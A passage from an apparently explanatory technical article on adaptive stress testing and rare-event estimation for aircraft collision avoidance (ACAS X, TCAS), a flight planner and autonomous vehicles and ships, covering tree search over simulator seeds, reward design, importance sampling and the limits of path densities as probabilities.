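The bonus must exceed the log likelihood that the search gives up to reach a failure, minus the penalty for missing. Suppose the most likely failure has a log likelihood of −60, and an ordinary flight has a log likelihood of −20 and a miss distance of 30. With no bonus, the failure scores −60 and the ordinary flight scores −20 − 30 = −50, so a perfect optimiser would return the ordinary flight. With any bonus above 10, the failure scores higher.

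The penalty for missing also depends on the units. A miss by 3,000 feet gives a penalty of 3,000 if distance is measured in feet, but about 0.5 in nautical miles. In the ACAS X problem, a run that avoids a near mid-air collision has a miss distance of at least 100 feet. With distance in feet, even without a bonus, a safe run can therefore score higher than a failing one only if it is more than $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as likely.

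Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between $R_E$ and $-d$ must be large enough, but their derivation makes this condition look easier to meet than it is. Its last line replaces the sum of logarithms with the product of the densities but leaves the bonus and the miss distance unchanged, so the two expressions aren't equal. If the densities multiply to something like $10^{-18}$, differences in likelihood are negligible compared with a distance in feet, and nearly any bonus would be enough. The reward that the program actually receives sums the logarithms, so the same differences can amount to dozens of points, or thousands in a long run with many disturbances.

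Raising the bonus beyond the threshold doesn't change which trajectory is best, but it can change what a limited search finds. In the self-driving truck study, Warner and colleagues gave a collision zero reward and subtracted a fixed penalty from runs without one, which is equivalent to a bonus. With a penalty of 500, 45% of the runs in training ended in a collision, and the average log density was about −2,470. With a penalty of 10,000, the figures were 96% and −5,360. The learner collided more often with the larger penalty, but through much less likely sensor errors. These were short trials of 300 runs each, and the settings in between do not follow a smooth trend (a penalty of 5,000 gave 55%). Still, a tester who wants *likely* failures has a reason not to set the bonus far above the threshold.

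### Searching a simulator through its random seeds

Lee's group used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It builds a tree of possible choices and spends more of its runs on the branches that have given good results. This requires returning to an earlier point in a run and making a different choice, which was awkward with ACAS X. The FAA had supplied a compiled program whose internal state was hidden, so the search could not save and restore it.

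They solved this by controlling the simulator's random number generator. A *seed* is a number that fixes what the generator produces next. The search picks a seed at each time step, and the simulator uses it to draw the disturbance from $p(x_t \mid s_t)$. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so the search can return to a point ten seconds into an encounter by restarting the simulator and replaying the first ten seeds. Each node of the tree is thus a list of seeds, and the search doesn't need access to the state of the aircraft or ACAS X. It only receives the density of the latest disturbance, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred.

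One iteration goes as follows:

1. **Decide whether to try a new seed.** Start at the root, which is the beginning of the encounter. If the search has visited the current node $N$ times and tried fewer than $kN^{\alpha}$ seeds there, it draws a new one at random. This rule is called *progressive widening*.
2. **Select a seed.** Among the seeds tried at this node, including any new one, take the seed $\bar{x}$ with the highest value of
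$$Q(\bar{x}) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N(\bar{x})}},$$
where $Q(\bar{x})$ is the average total reward from this point on in earlier runs that used the seed, and $N(\bar{x})$ is how many such runs there were. Advance the simulator by one step and repeat from step 1 at the next node.
3. **Expand the tree.** On reaching a point that isn't in the tree yet, add it as a new node.
4. **Roll out.** From there, draw seeds uniformly at random until the run ends.
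5. **Update.** Pass the rewards back up the branch and adjust the averages. If the whole run has the highest total so far, save its seeds.

Progressive widening is necessary because there are so many seeds. If every visit used a new seed, the search would never revisit a branch and the averages would be meaningless. With the published settings, $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, a search of 2,000 iterations tries about 320 seeds at the first time step, or roughly one new seed for every six visits.

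The square root in step 2 gives a larger bonus to seeds that the search has rarely tried. Lee and colleagues set $c$ to 100. At a node with 100 visits, a seed tried once gets an extra 215 points and a seed tried 25 times gets 43, so one bad result does not permanently rule out a branch.

A uniformly random seed produces an ordinary draw from the disturbance model, so each rollout is crude Monte Carlo from some point in the encounter onwards. The search uses the tree to choose which points to continue from. The last step saves the best run separately because that run may well occur during a rollout, whose individual steps never enter the tree. Also, $Q$ is an average, so a branch that contains one likely collision among many safe flights can have a mediocre value.

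Tree search with progressive widening converges to the best solution as the number of iterations goes to infinity, but it has no comparable guarantee after 2,000 iterations. A failure it returns may not be the most likely one, and a safe flight does not prove that no failure exists. Each search also fixes the starting position, so "most likely" here means most likely given that position.

### The failures that the search found

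For encounters between two aircraft, the group drew 100 starting positions from the Lincoln Laboratory model and ran one search of 2,000 iterations from each. Eighteen of these searches found a near mid-air collision. The group then ran 100 searches of 1,000 iterations with three aircraft, which started on a circle and flew towards its centre, and 25 of these found a near mid-air collision.

Lee and colleagues sorted the failures by hand. Several came from unlucky timing. In one, aircraft 1 receives an advisory to climb while it is above aircraft 2. Before its pilot reacts, the two aircraft cross in altitude, so the pilot starts climbing towards the other aircraft. ACAS X later reverses the advisory, but the pilots' delay leaves too little time, and the failure occurs 36 seconds into the encounter. In another encounter, a similar crossing is made worse because one aircraft is turning at about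 one and a half times the standard rate while the other descends fast.

In other cases, the pilots are the main problem. Some fly hard in the opposite direction to the advisory during the five-second delay and only then obey. ACAS X resolved most encounters of this kind, usually failing only when the manoeuvre was very aggressive. In other encounters, two aircraft are about to pass safely at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerates vertically towards the other. Lee and colleagues consider this even rarer than the disturbance model implies, because the real system warns pilots of nearby traffic before it issues any advisory, and the simulator omits these warnings.

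The likelihood term only ranks failures that start from the same position, and from many positions the most likely failure may still involve a reckless pilot. Engineers therefore had to judge for themselves whether each scenario could really occur.

The three-aircraft searches were more useful because they exposed a weakness in the coordination between aircraft. Coordination messages determine which aircraft in each pair climbs and which descends. With three aircraft, one can receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally it stays level while the others go over and under it. In the encounters the search found, all three received conflicting messages. ACAS X gave them all the same vertical rate, and they closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The development team already knew of this problem, and the developers of both TCAS and ACAS X were working on it.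 Still, the search reached a real design fault without any information about how the coordination works.

The group compared tree search with crude Monte Carlo by giving both the same amount of time on the same laptop, since tree search does extra computation between simulations. Each method started from 100 two-aircraft encounters and kept the best run it found. Tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the time limit grew, while crude Monte Carlo found none at any time limit.

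### Failures of one system but not the other

A team about to replace TCAS also wants to know where the new system does worse than the old one. *Differential adaptive stress testing* searches for encounters in which the system under test fails and a baseline system does not. Running an ordinary search on ACAS X and then replaying each failure with TCAS may turn up only encounters in which both systems fail, because the search doesn't take TCAS's behavior into account.

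Lee and colleagues instead run two copies of the simulator side by side, one with each system, and feed both the same seeds. The reward combines their results. For a run in which the system under test fails and the baseline doesn't, it adds up to

$$G = R_E + d_{\text{base}} + \log p_{\text{test}} + \log p_{\text{base}},$$

where $d_{\text{base}}$ is the miss distance in the baseline's simulation and the last two terms are the log likelihoods of the two trajectories. A failure of the baseline would subtract $R_E$. Because the pair of simulators accepts seeds and returns a reward just as a single simulator does, the same tree search works without changes.

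The paper describes the result as the most likely failure of one system and not the other, but the run with the highest reward isn't necessarily that one. In ordinary AST, all failing runs get the same bonus, so only their likelihood affects how they rank. Here the bonus includes $d_{\text{base}}$, which varies from run to run. If distance is measured in feet, an extra 500 feet of separation in the TCAS simulation would add 500 points, enough to outweigh an enormous loss of likelihood. A constant bonus for a safe baseline would avoid this.

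The same seeds produce the same pilot behaviour in both simulations only as long as ACAS X and TCAS act alike. After their advisories differ, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed may produce a different turn or climb in each simulation. Some of the difference in outcomes may therefore come from the pilots' behaviour.

The group searched 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best trajectories from each. With ACAS X under test, 28 trajectories from 10 positions were failures. With the roles of ACAS X and TCAS reversed, 39 trajectories from 22 positions were failures. These counts don't measure how often either system fails.

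In one scenario, two aircraft approach each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advises both to level off, but they are moving too fast to do so before they cross in altitude. It then strengthens the advisories in the original directions, which now bring the aircraft back together. In the parallel simulation, TCAS issues no advisory and the aircraft pass safely. In two other scenarios, TCAS avoids the failure because it alerts earlier. Lee and colleagues attribute part of the difference to ACAS X's late alerts, which are meant to avoid bothering pilots unnecessarily.

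TCAS failures often involve reversed advisories. In one encounter, two aircraft fly almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS issues its advisories just as they cross, so obeying brings them closer together. It then reverses the advisories, but the pilots react late and the aircraft cross again, and then a third time, when the failure occurs. In the same encounter, ACAS X alerts slightly earlier and keeps its advisories unchanged, probably because it tracks the other aircraft better. Both systems estimate the other aircraft's vertical speed from altitude readings in steps of 25 feet, but ACAS X uses a more accurate filter.

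### A flight planner that failed in nearly the same way thousands of times

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to software, then still in development, that plans an aircraft's route. The software takes a list of waypoints and wind conditions and computes a detailed path of straight lines and turns. A failure occurs when the reported length of a turn differs by more than 10 feet from the length implied by the turn's angle and radius. The disturbances are the positions of the waypoints and the wind at each. An expert chose the distribution of the waypoints, and the distribution of the winds came from weather data.

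The planner needs the complete route before it can compute anything, so the reward can't arrive step by step. Moss's group treated each waypoint as one step of the tree search but ran the planner only at the end of each rollout. They also changed the reward so that larger errors score higher. If $m$ is the largest error in feet, a failing route scores

$$100 \left[\log p(\mathbf{x}) + 100 \log \frac{m}{10}\right].$$

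The expression in brackets is the logarithm of $p(\mathbf{x})\,(m/10)^{100}$. Doubling the error therefore makes up for the route being $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times less likely. The search mostly favors severe failures, and this reward does not ensure that the best result is the most likely failure.

Multiplying by 100 can also make a mild failure score worse than a safe route. For a failure with a log likelihood of −200 and an error of 20 feet, the expression in brackets is about −131, so the route scores −13,100. A safe route with the same log likelihood and a miss distance of 400, which is close to the average for random routes, isn't multiplied and scores −600. The factor is meant to reward failure, but it does so only when the error is large enough to make the expression in brackets positive.

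Moss and colleagues compared tree search with crude Monte Carlo and with the *cross-entropy method*, which repeatedly draws samples, keeps the best ones and fits a new proposal distribution to them. They also sampled routes from a navigational database, the developers' usual source of tests. With each method, they ran the planner 5,000 times on flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles.

| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | Run with the first failure |
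|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 4,394 | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Crude Monte Carlo | 5 | 128 |
| Navigational database | 0 | none |

Many of the 4,394 failures are variations of the same problem, because after about 500 runs the search had found a type of route that fails and kept returning to it with small changes. Across all the methods, many failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, which a real flight plan would rarely contain. Some failures that only tree search found were more interesting. In one, two waypoints are about 490 feet apart, and the planner draws a turn that continues about three nautical miles past its intended end.

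Crude Monte Carlo found the fewest failures of the three methods that used the simulated distribution, but its result is the easiest to interpret. Five failures in 5,000 independent draws give a failure probability of about 0.1% for randomly generated routes, with a relative error of around 45%. The database produced no failures in the same number of runs, which suggests that published routes lead to failures less often.

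Moss and colleagues also report that the failures tree search found were more likely than those crude Monte Carlo found. They define the comparison as a ratio of two log likelihoods, but the values they list don't fit that definition (one is about $10^{-161}$), so the size of the advantage is unclear.

### Recent versions of the method

The flight planner study found thousands of similar failures, and later work has tried to make the search find more varied ones. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) describes this as a general trend, citing studies of self-driving electric ferries among its examples, and notes that others have applied the method to language models.

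The problem persists in the truck study. Warner and colleagues found that the collisions from AST followed a few similar patterns. They used principal component analysis, which summarises many sequences by their main directions of variation, to reduce 300 collisions to three typical patterns of sensor error. Replaying these patterns caused collisions in every scenario they tried. But the patterns also contained errors that did nothing to cause the crash. A collision required the truck to perceive the other car too far to the left, yet the learner first pushed the perceived position to the right. An engineer who replays such a failure therefore has to work out which errors caused it.

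The truck study also trained a *policy*, a neural network that chooses disturbances, in place of a search tree. Lee and colleagues already cite a 2018 study that did this for self-driving cars. A policy can be reused in new encounters, whereas a tree search has to start again for each one. When Warner's group made the other car cut in five metres closer or farther away, the trained policy still caused a collision in all 100 runs of each variant.

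Sitorus and colleagues chose a policy for the same reason in their ship study, where it steers two vessels towards a ship whose collision-avoidance system can respond to only one threat at a time. Like Lee's group, they could not access much of the simulator's internal state. Instead of replaying seeds, they gave the policy a memory of what it had observed during the run. The memory made little measurable difference. Over five training runs, policies with memory caused a collision in 66.8% of cases on average, compared with 65.2% for the same algorithm without it. Individual runs without memory ranged from 58% to 71%.

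Sitorus and colleagues also had to deal with reckless behaviour by the other vessels. In earlier ship studies, the adversary adjusted the other vessel's motion at short, fixed intervals, which could produce erratic paths and ships that constantly steered towards their target. Sitorus and colleagues let the policy choose only a new waypoint, and only when a vessel gets near its current one. It can do this at most five times per vessel, and each change of direction is limited to 30 degrees.

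A larger change is that the reward has no term for how likely the vessels' routes are in real traffic. One term favours smooth changes of direction, and another favours heading for a point where the vessel can intercept the ship. The smoothness term resembles the original likelihood term because it is based on the logarithm of a bell-shaped density, but nobody fitted that density to the way ships move. The search therefore favours collisions in which the vessels' routes look plausible. This is closer to falsification with a preference for smooth trajectories than to a search for the most likely failure, although Sitorus and colleagues present it as a form of AST.

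The best-documented policy caused collisions in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it had trained on, so the result doesn't show how it would do in new ones. In some of the remaining 32, the other vessels were too slow or too far away to reach the ship. The group then changed the system under test so that the ship avoided others by turning left instead of right. The old policy caused 19 collisions against this version. After another 10 million training steps with both versions of the system, it caused 55.

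## Aircraft collision avoidance: why the failures found do not give the collision rate

Tree search found a near mid-air collision from 18% of the starting positions that Lee's group gave it. The same paper reprints results from simulation studies at Lincoln Laboratory, in which about one encounter in 5,700 with ACAS X ended in a near mid-air collision. The first rate is about a thousand times the second, but both can be right, because the first measures how often a search found a near mid-air collision and the second measures how often one occurred in simulated encounters.

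### The measured risk

The Lincoln Laboratory studies ran TCAS and a prototype of ACAS X on large sets of simulated encounters. Lee and colleagues give these probabilities of a near mid-air collision per encounter:

| Encounter set | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | $2.179 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.744 \times 10^{-4}$ | 20.0% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | $4.361 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.627 \times 10^{-4}$ | 16.8% |
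| SA01 | 100,000 | $4.106 \times 10^{-2}$ | $1.873 \times 10^{-2}$ | 54.4% |

The paper prints 19.57% for LLCEM, but the probabilities it reports give 20.0%. If every encounter counted equally, the LLCEM row would correspond to about 1,298 near mid-air collisions with TCAS and 1,039 with ACAS X. Each probability would then have a relative error of about 3%, so chance could hardly explain a 20% reduction. Such studies often weight their encounters, which changes the error, but the encounter sets are large.

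With TCAS, encounters in SA01 are almost 200 times as likely to end in a near mid-air collision as those in LLCEM. SA01 probably consists of hard cases, since its name matches a 2005 encounter model that focused on one safety issue, SA01a. A failure probability refers to a particular population of encounters, and ACAS X reduces the risk by half in one population and by a sixth in another.

Test flights can't supply these numbers. The survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that the developers of ACAS X flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests. Even if those encounters had been drawn at random and none had led to a near mid-air collision, the $3/N$ rule would only have put the probability of one per encounter below about 1%.

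Converting a probability per encounter into a rate per flight hour also requires knowing how often encounters happen. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, counted 406,728 encounters in 18.2 million flight hours, mostly flown by aircraft in contact with air traffic control. That is about 0.022 encounters per hour (the paper gives 0.021). Multiplying this rate by the LLCEM probabilities gives roughly one near mid-air collision per 205,000 flight hours with TCAS and one per 257,000 with ACAS X.

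These rates are much less certain than the comparison between the two systems. The encounter rate is a national average from 2008 over all altitudes and times of day. The 2025 survey estimates that fewer than one near mid-air collision in ten is an actual collision, which would mean fewer than one collision per 2 million flight hours with TCAS. The survey's accident figures imply about one per 640 million hours for jet transports. The first figure is too far above the second to predict it, though the two are consistent because the first is only an upper limit and covers many smaller aircraft.

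Safety studies often avoid part of this problem by reporting a *risk ratio*, the probability of a near mid-air collision with a collision avoidance system divided by the probability without one. The encounter rate cancels out in this ratio.

### How these studies sample encounters

LLCEM stands for the Lincoln Laboratory encounter model, which also supplied the pilots' behaviour in the tree search. Kochenderfer's group built it from nine months of radar data. A simulated encounter normally starts 40 seconds before the aircraft are closest. The model samples the aircraft's speeds, turns and climb rates, and the horizontal and vertical distances by which they would miss each other without a collision avoidance system.

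Most encounters drawn this way have large miss distances and are harmless with or without a system. Kochenderfer and colleagues therefore recommend importance sampling. They keep everything the model has drawn except the two miss distances, and replace those with draws from distributions that favour small values. Let $h_i$ and $v_i$ be the new horizontal and vertical distances in encounter $i$, $f$ and $g$ the densities they come from, and $\mathbf{y}_i$ everything else about the encounter. The estimate is then

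$$P(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{encounter}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{encounter } i \text{ fails}\}\;\frac{p(h_i, v_i \mid \mathbf{y}_i)}{f(h_i)\,g(v_i)},$$

where NMAC stands for near mid-air collision and the fraction is the weight from the importance sampling formula.

In their example, 95% of the horizontal distances are below 500 feet, and the vertical distances follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 500 feet. About 17% of encounters would be near mid-air collisions if nobody intervened. Suppose the radar-based model produces such encounters only 0.1% of the time. These encounters then have an average weight of 0.001/0.17, or about 0.006, so about 170 of them count as one ordinary encounter.

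The other 5% of horizontal distances matter too, because a collision avoidance system can cause a collision between two aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. Nearly all real encounters have a horizontal miss distance above 500 feet, so that distance alone gives a failure among them a weight close to 20. A small batch may contain no such failure and give too low an estimate, as happened with the second sensor glitch in the toy example.

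Somebody has to choose $f$ and $g$ by hand. Kim and Kochenderfer (2016), in *Improving aircraft collision risk estimation using the cross-entropy method*, instead used the cross-entropy method to learn the proposal from the simulations. This method also found failures in the flight planner, but its original use is estimation. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, describe it as adaptive importance sampling. It looks for the proposal closest to the failure distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

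Corso and colleagues explain the procedure. The tester picks a family of distributions $q(\mathbf{x}; \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for adjustable settings such as the mean and spread, and starts close to the disturbance model. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw encounters from the current proposal $q(\mathbf{x}; \theta_k)$, simulate them and give each a score $c(\mathbf{x})$, such as the miss distance, that is lower for more dangerous runs.
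2. Set a temporary threshold $\epsilon_k$ so that a fixed share of the encounters, often between 1% and 20%, score below it. This gives the method something to learn from even when no run has failed yet.
3. Fit the next proposal to those encounters, using their weights:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\{c(\mathbf{x}_i) < \epsilon_k\}\;\frac{p(\mathbf{x}_i)}{q(\mathbf{x}_i;\theta_k)}\;\log q(\mathbf{x}_i;\theta).$$

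Kim and Kochenderfer used proposal distributions from the exponential family because the third step then has an exact solution. For a normal distribution, which belongs to this family, the new mean is the weighted average of the selected encounters. Once the temporary threshold reaches the real definition of failure, draws from the final proposal give the probability estimate.

Like tree search, this method uses earlier runs to choose later ones. But the tester can calculate the density $q(\mathbf{x})$ for every encounter that the final proposal produces, and so can weight every failure. Tree search provides no such density, because nobody calculates how likely the search was to reach a particular failure.

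The learned proposal can still miss failures. A single normal distribution has one peak, but near mid-air collisions happen in several ways, such as badly timed altitude crossings and sudden dives. If the early rounds contain only one of these types, the proposal may concentrate on it and almost never sample the others.

### What the 18% measures

Lee's group used starting positions that were realistic but "likely to lead to NMAC" (near mid-air collision), so the 18% doesn't describe ordinary flights. Each search also had 2,000 attempts and counted as a success if its best run ended in an NMAC.

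Changing only the number of runs can produce almost any find rate. Suppose every run from every starting position has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a near mid-air collision, and the search samples runs independently at random. It would find a failure from about 2% of the starting positions after 200 runs each, 18% after 2,000 and 86% after 20,000, even though the aircraft and their software would be equally safe in all three cases. In Lee and colleagues' timed comparison, tree search likewise found more failures the longer it ran.

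We can't infer a probability of 1 in 10,000 from the 18% either, because tree search doesn't draw its runs independently. If its guidance made the search as effective as a hundred times as many random draws, the same 18% would correspond to a probability of 1 in a million.

The measured probability doesn't fit the search experiment well. If every run had failed with probability $1.744 \times 10^{-4}$, 2,000 random draws would have found a failure from about 29% of the starting positions, which is more than tree search managed. Yet crude Monte Carlo found none at any time limit tested. One possible reason is that the risk is concentrated in a few starting positions. Another is that Lee's simulator had perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed, which would make failures less likely than in the Lincoln Laboratory studies. The search also tested version 0.8.5 of the ACAS X library, while the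 table refers to version 0.10.3. The thousandfold gap therefore doesn't measure how much tree search speeds up the discovery of failures.

The 25% find rate for three aircraft is even less representative of real traffic. The simulator placed the aircraft so that they would all meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that encounters between two aircraft are by far the most common. Comparing 25% with 18% doesn't show how much a third aircraft adds to the danger.

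### Why a path density is not a probability

Lee and colleagues also give a probability density for each failure they describe. The density is $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ for the encounter in which the aircraft cross in altitude before one pilot reacts. They call this an unnormalised measure of likelihood, and it is easy to misread as the chance of such an encounter.

A density is a probability per unit of the variable, so it changes with the units. A climb-rate density of 0.02 per foot per second is about 0.0003 per foot per minute. Suppose the simulator draws a new climb rate for each aircraft in each of the 36 seconds before this failure. Switching from feet per second to feet per minute would then divide the density of the whole path by $60^{72}$, or about $10^{128}$, without making the encounter any rarer. The Lincoln Laboratory model sorts many of its variables into bins, and if the published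 number partly consists of bin probabilities, that part depends on the width of the bins instead.

The density also depends on the number of steps, because each step multiplies it by another factor. Over 36 one-second steps, $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ corresponds to an average factor of about 0.33 per step. A harmless flight with the same average factor would have a density of about $10^{-24}$ after 50 seconds. Such small numbers needn't mean that anything unusual has happened. For example, any particular sequence of 57 coin tosses has a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-18}$, but 57 tosses always produce some such sequence.

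Another published density can't be read as a probability. In one encounter from the comparison with TCAS, an aircraft turns while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and the density is $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$. That exceeds the $1.744 \times 10^{-4}$ that the LLCEM study measured for *all* near mid-air collisions with the same version of ACAS X. One exact trajectory can't be more common than all failures combined, and Lee and colleagues describe this kind of manoeuvre as very rare.

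The density also leaves out how likely the starting position is. For an encounter with a density of $4.3 \times 10^{-11}$, the group doubted whether aircraft could ordinarily get into the starting position. The paper occasionally ranks failures from different starting positions by density, which ignores how likely each position is. The ranking makes sense for runs of the same length from the same starting position, because their densities have the same units and the same number of factors.

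### Three systems with the same most likely failure

Even a correct comparison of densities says nothing about how many similar trajectories also fail. A system with only two disturbances makes this easy to calculate. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and follow the standard normal distribution, so that the disturbance model is

$$p(x_1, x_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-r^2/2}, \qquad r = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}.$$

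The density depends only on the distance $r$ from the origin, and the most likely failure is the failing point nearest to it. Consider three systems whose nearest failure is at a distance of exactly 4:

- System A fails only inside a small disc of radius 0.1, centred on the point $(4.1, 0)$.
- System B fails whenever $x_1$ is at least 4, so its failures fill a half-plane.
- System C fails everywhere outside the circle of radius 4.

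A perfect search for the most likely failure would return $(4, 0)$ for A and B. For C it would return some point on the circle, possibly also $(4, 0)$. The density at the returned point is $e^{-8}/2\pi$, or $5.3 \times 10^{-5}$, in all three cases.

The failure probabilities are very different. For A, multiplying the disc's area, $0.01\pi$, by the density at its centre gives about $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$. For B, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 4 is $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. For C, integrating the density over the region outside the circle gives exactly $e^{-8}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$.

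| System | Density at the most likely failure | Failure probability | Crude Monte Carlo runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (disc) | $5.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 88 million |
| B (half-plane) | $5.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 3.2 million |
| C (outside the circle) | $5.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 300,000 |

System C fails about 300 times as often as A. An engineer who knew only the most likely failure of each could not tell the two systems apart without also knowing something about the shape of the failing region.

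The gap widens with more disturbances. With ten independent disturbances instead of two, a system that fails whenever $r$ is above 4 fails in about 10% of runs, while one that fails whenever $x_1$ is above 4 still fails in 0.003%. The nearest failure is again at a distance of 4 in both. An aircraft encounter has several disturbances per second for most of a minute, so the failure probabilities of two systems could differ far more, even if their nearest failures were at the same distance.

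In the ACAS X encounters, a collision that depends on two aircraft crossing within a particular few seconds may resemble the disc, because slightly different timing would avoid it. A collision caused by a steep dive may resemble the half-plane, if steeper dives also cause collisions. Both comparisons are guesses, because a single trajectory doesn't show how large the failing region around it is.

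### Thirty-nine failures and twenty-eight

The differential searches looked for cases where one system fails and the other does not. They found 39 failing trajectories for TCAS and 28 for ACAS X. Lee and colleagues note that TCAS had 39.3% more, and find it reassuring that this agrees qualitatively with Monte Carlo studies in which ACAS X was safer.

The counts are weak evidence for that. If the 67 trajectories were independent and each were equally likely to come from either search, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The trajectories also aren't independent, because the ten best from one starting position may be small variations of a single failure. One more ACAS X starting position with ten failing trajectories would have raised 28 to 38 and nearly erased the difference.

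Counting starting positions removes this problem. The search found a TCAS failure from 22 of 2,700 starting positions and an ACAS X failure from 10 of 2,700. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 5% of the time, so the case for a real difference is better than the trajectory counts suggest. But the search could succeed from more starting positions for TCAS either because TCAS fails more often or because its failures are easier for this search to reach.

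In an ordinary simulation study, such counts *would* settle which system is safer. Encounters in which both systems fail add equally to both probabilities, so

$$P_{\text{TCAS}} - P_{\text{ACAS X}} = P(\text{only TCAS fails}) - P(\text{only ACAS X fails}).$$

For LLCEM the left side is $4.35 \times 10^{-5}$, or about one encounter in 23,000. The two terms on the right could be $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $0.65 \times 10^{-5}$, which would mean that ACAS X introduces few new failures. They could also be $15 \times 10^{-5}$ and $10.65 \times 10^{-5}$, which would mean that it introduces many new failures but removes even more old ones. We can't determine which from the ratio of 39 to 28, because the search selected encounters for their rewards instead of drawing them from the encounter model.

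The percentages don't help much either. ACAS X had 28% fewer failing trajectories and 55% fewer failing starts. The measured reductions range from 17% to 54%, so some agreement was almost certain.

### What the collision rates hide

The searches were much better at showing engineers how the systems fail. The clearest example is the coordination fault between three aircraft. Kochenderfer's encounter model contains only pairs of aircraft, so this fault adds nothing to the LLCEM probability of $1.744 \times 10^{-4}$, and a study with ten times as many encounters from the same model would not have revealed it.

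The 20% reduction is also a net figure, so it does not show whether ACAS X handles some encounters worse than TCAS. The differential search found encounters in which it does, several of them because ACAS X alerts later. In return, airlines get fewer alerts. In the Lincoln Laboratory studies, the number of alerts on a set of 293,101 encounters fell from 252,656 with TCAS to 121,267 with ACAS X. Designers need both the trajectories and the rates to weigh a particular kind of failure against a particular number of unnecessary alerts.

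The two kinds of result can also support each other. Many of the TCAS failures that the search found involve reversed advisories. On the same encounter set, ACAS X issued 556 reversals and TCAS issued 1,029. This difference gives engineers a specific explanation to test for the drop in collision risk, but it doesn't prove that fewer reversals caused the drop.

A large simulation study also produces failing runs that engineers can replay, but the search needs fewer simulations if they mainly want examples of failures. The search used 200,000 simulations for the 100 two-aircraft starts, compared with almost 6 million encounters in the LLCEM study.

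### Both results depend on the traffic model

The encounter model determines how likely each disturbance is, so it affects the search as well as the estimate. Its radar data cover December 2007 to August 2008 and come almost entirely from aircraft with pilots on board. Kochenderfer and colleagues warn against applying the model to unmanned aircraft without adjustment, because these may turn and climb differently and air traffic controllers may handle them differently.

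Failure probabilities are very sensitive to such assumptions. If the disturbances in the half-plane example have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the probability of failure rises from $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ to about $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$. An error of 10% in the standard deviation therefore makes the estimate wrong by a factor of more than four. Running more simulations with the wrong standard deviation would reduce the sampling error but would not correct this one. In the Lincoln Laboratory studies, the probability for TCAS is twice as high on SAVAL as on LLCEM, a far larger difference than sampling error would explain.

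The most likely failure stays at $(4, 0)$ in this example, but it can change in others. In System C, every point on the circle was equally likely before, but if only $x_2$ has the larger spread, the most likely failures are at $(0, 4)$ and $(0, -4)$. A search with the wrong model would still find a real failure, but perhaps not the one engineers should fix first.

A new traffic model doesn't always require new simulations. If the tester has stored the runs from an importance sampling study, they can reweight the same failures by replacing $p(\mathbf{x})$ with the new density. This works as long as the old proposal produced enough of the encounters that are likely under the new model. The tester can also recalculate the densities of the failures from a tree search, but the search, guided by the old model, may have abandoned a part of the tree that contains a more likely failure.

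Data from real flights can show when the model is out of date. Every time TCAS or ACAS X issues an advisory to climb or descend, it also broadcasts that advisory. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes a US programme that collects these broadcasts, along with tracking data on nearby aircraft. Analysts can then compare the encounters that trigger advisories in real flights with the simulated ones.

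## Gaussian noise: from the most likely failure to a probability

System B in the aircraft example fails whenever $x_1$, a standard normal disturbance, is at least 4. A perfect search returns the most likely failure, $x_1 = 4$, but not the failure probability of $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. Crude Monte Carlo needs 3.2 million runs to estimate that probability with a relative error of 10%. Importance sampling with a proposal centred on the search result needs about 450 runs for the same accuracy.

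### Centring the proposal on the failure

System B's other disturbance has no effect on whether it fails, so we can leave it out and write $x$ for $x_1$. The disturbance model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proposal is the same bell curve moved to a mean of 4. The weight of a run is the ratio of the two densities:

$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}} = e^{8-4x}.$$

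A failure at exactly 4 has a weight of $e^{-8}$, or $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$. Failures further out have smaller weights, such as $6.1 \times 10^{-6}$ at 5.

The number of runs depends on the variance of the estimate, and for that we need the second moment, the average squared weight with safe runs counted as zero. One of the two factors of $w$ turns the proposal density $q$ back into the disturbance model $p$:

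$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathbf{1}\{x \ge 4\}\,w(x)^2\big] &= \int_4^\infty p(x)\,w(x)\,dx \\
&= \int_4^\infty \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2 + 8 - 4x}\,dx \\
&= e^{16}\int_4^\infty \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(x+4)^2/2}\,dx \\
&= e^{16}\,\Phi(-8) \approx 5.5 \times 10^{-9},
\end{aligned}
$$

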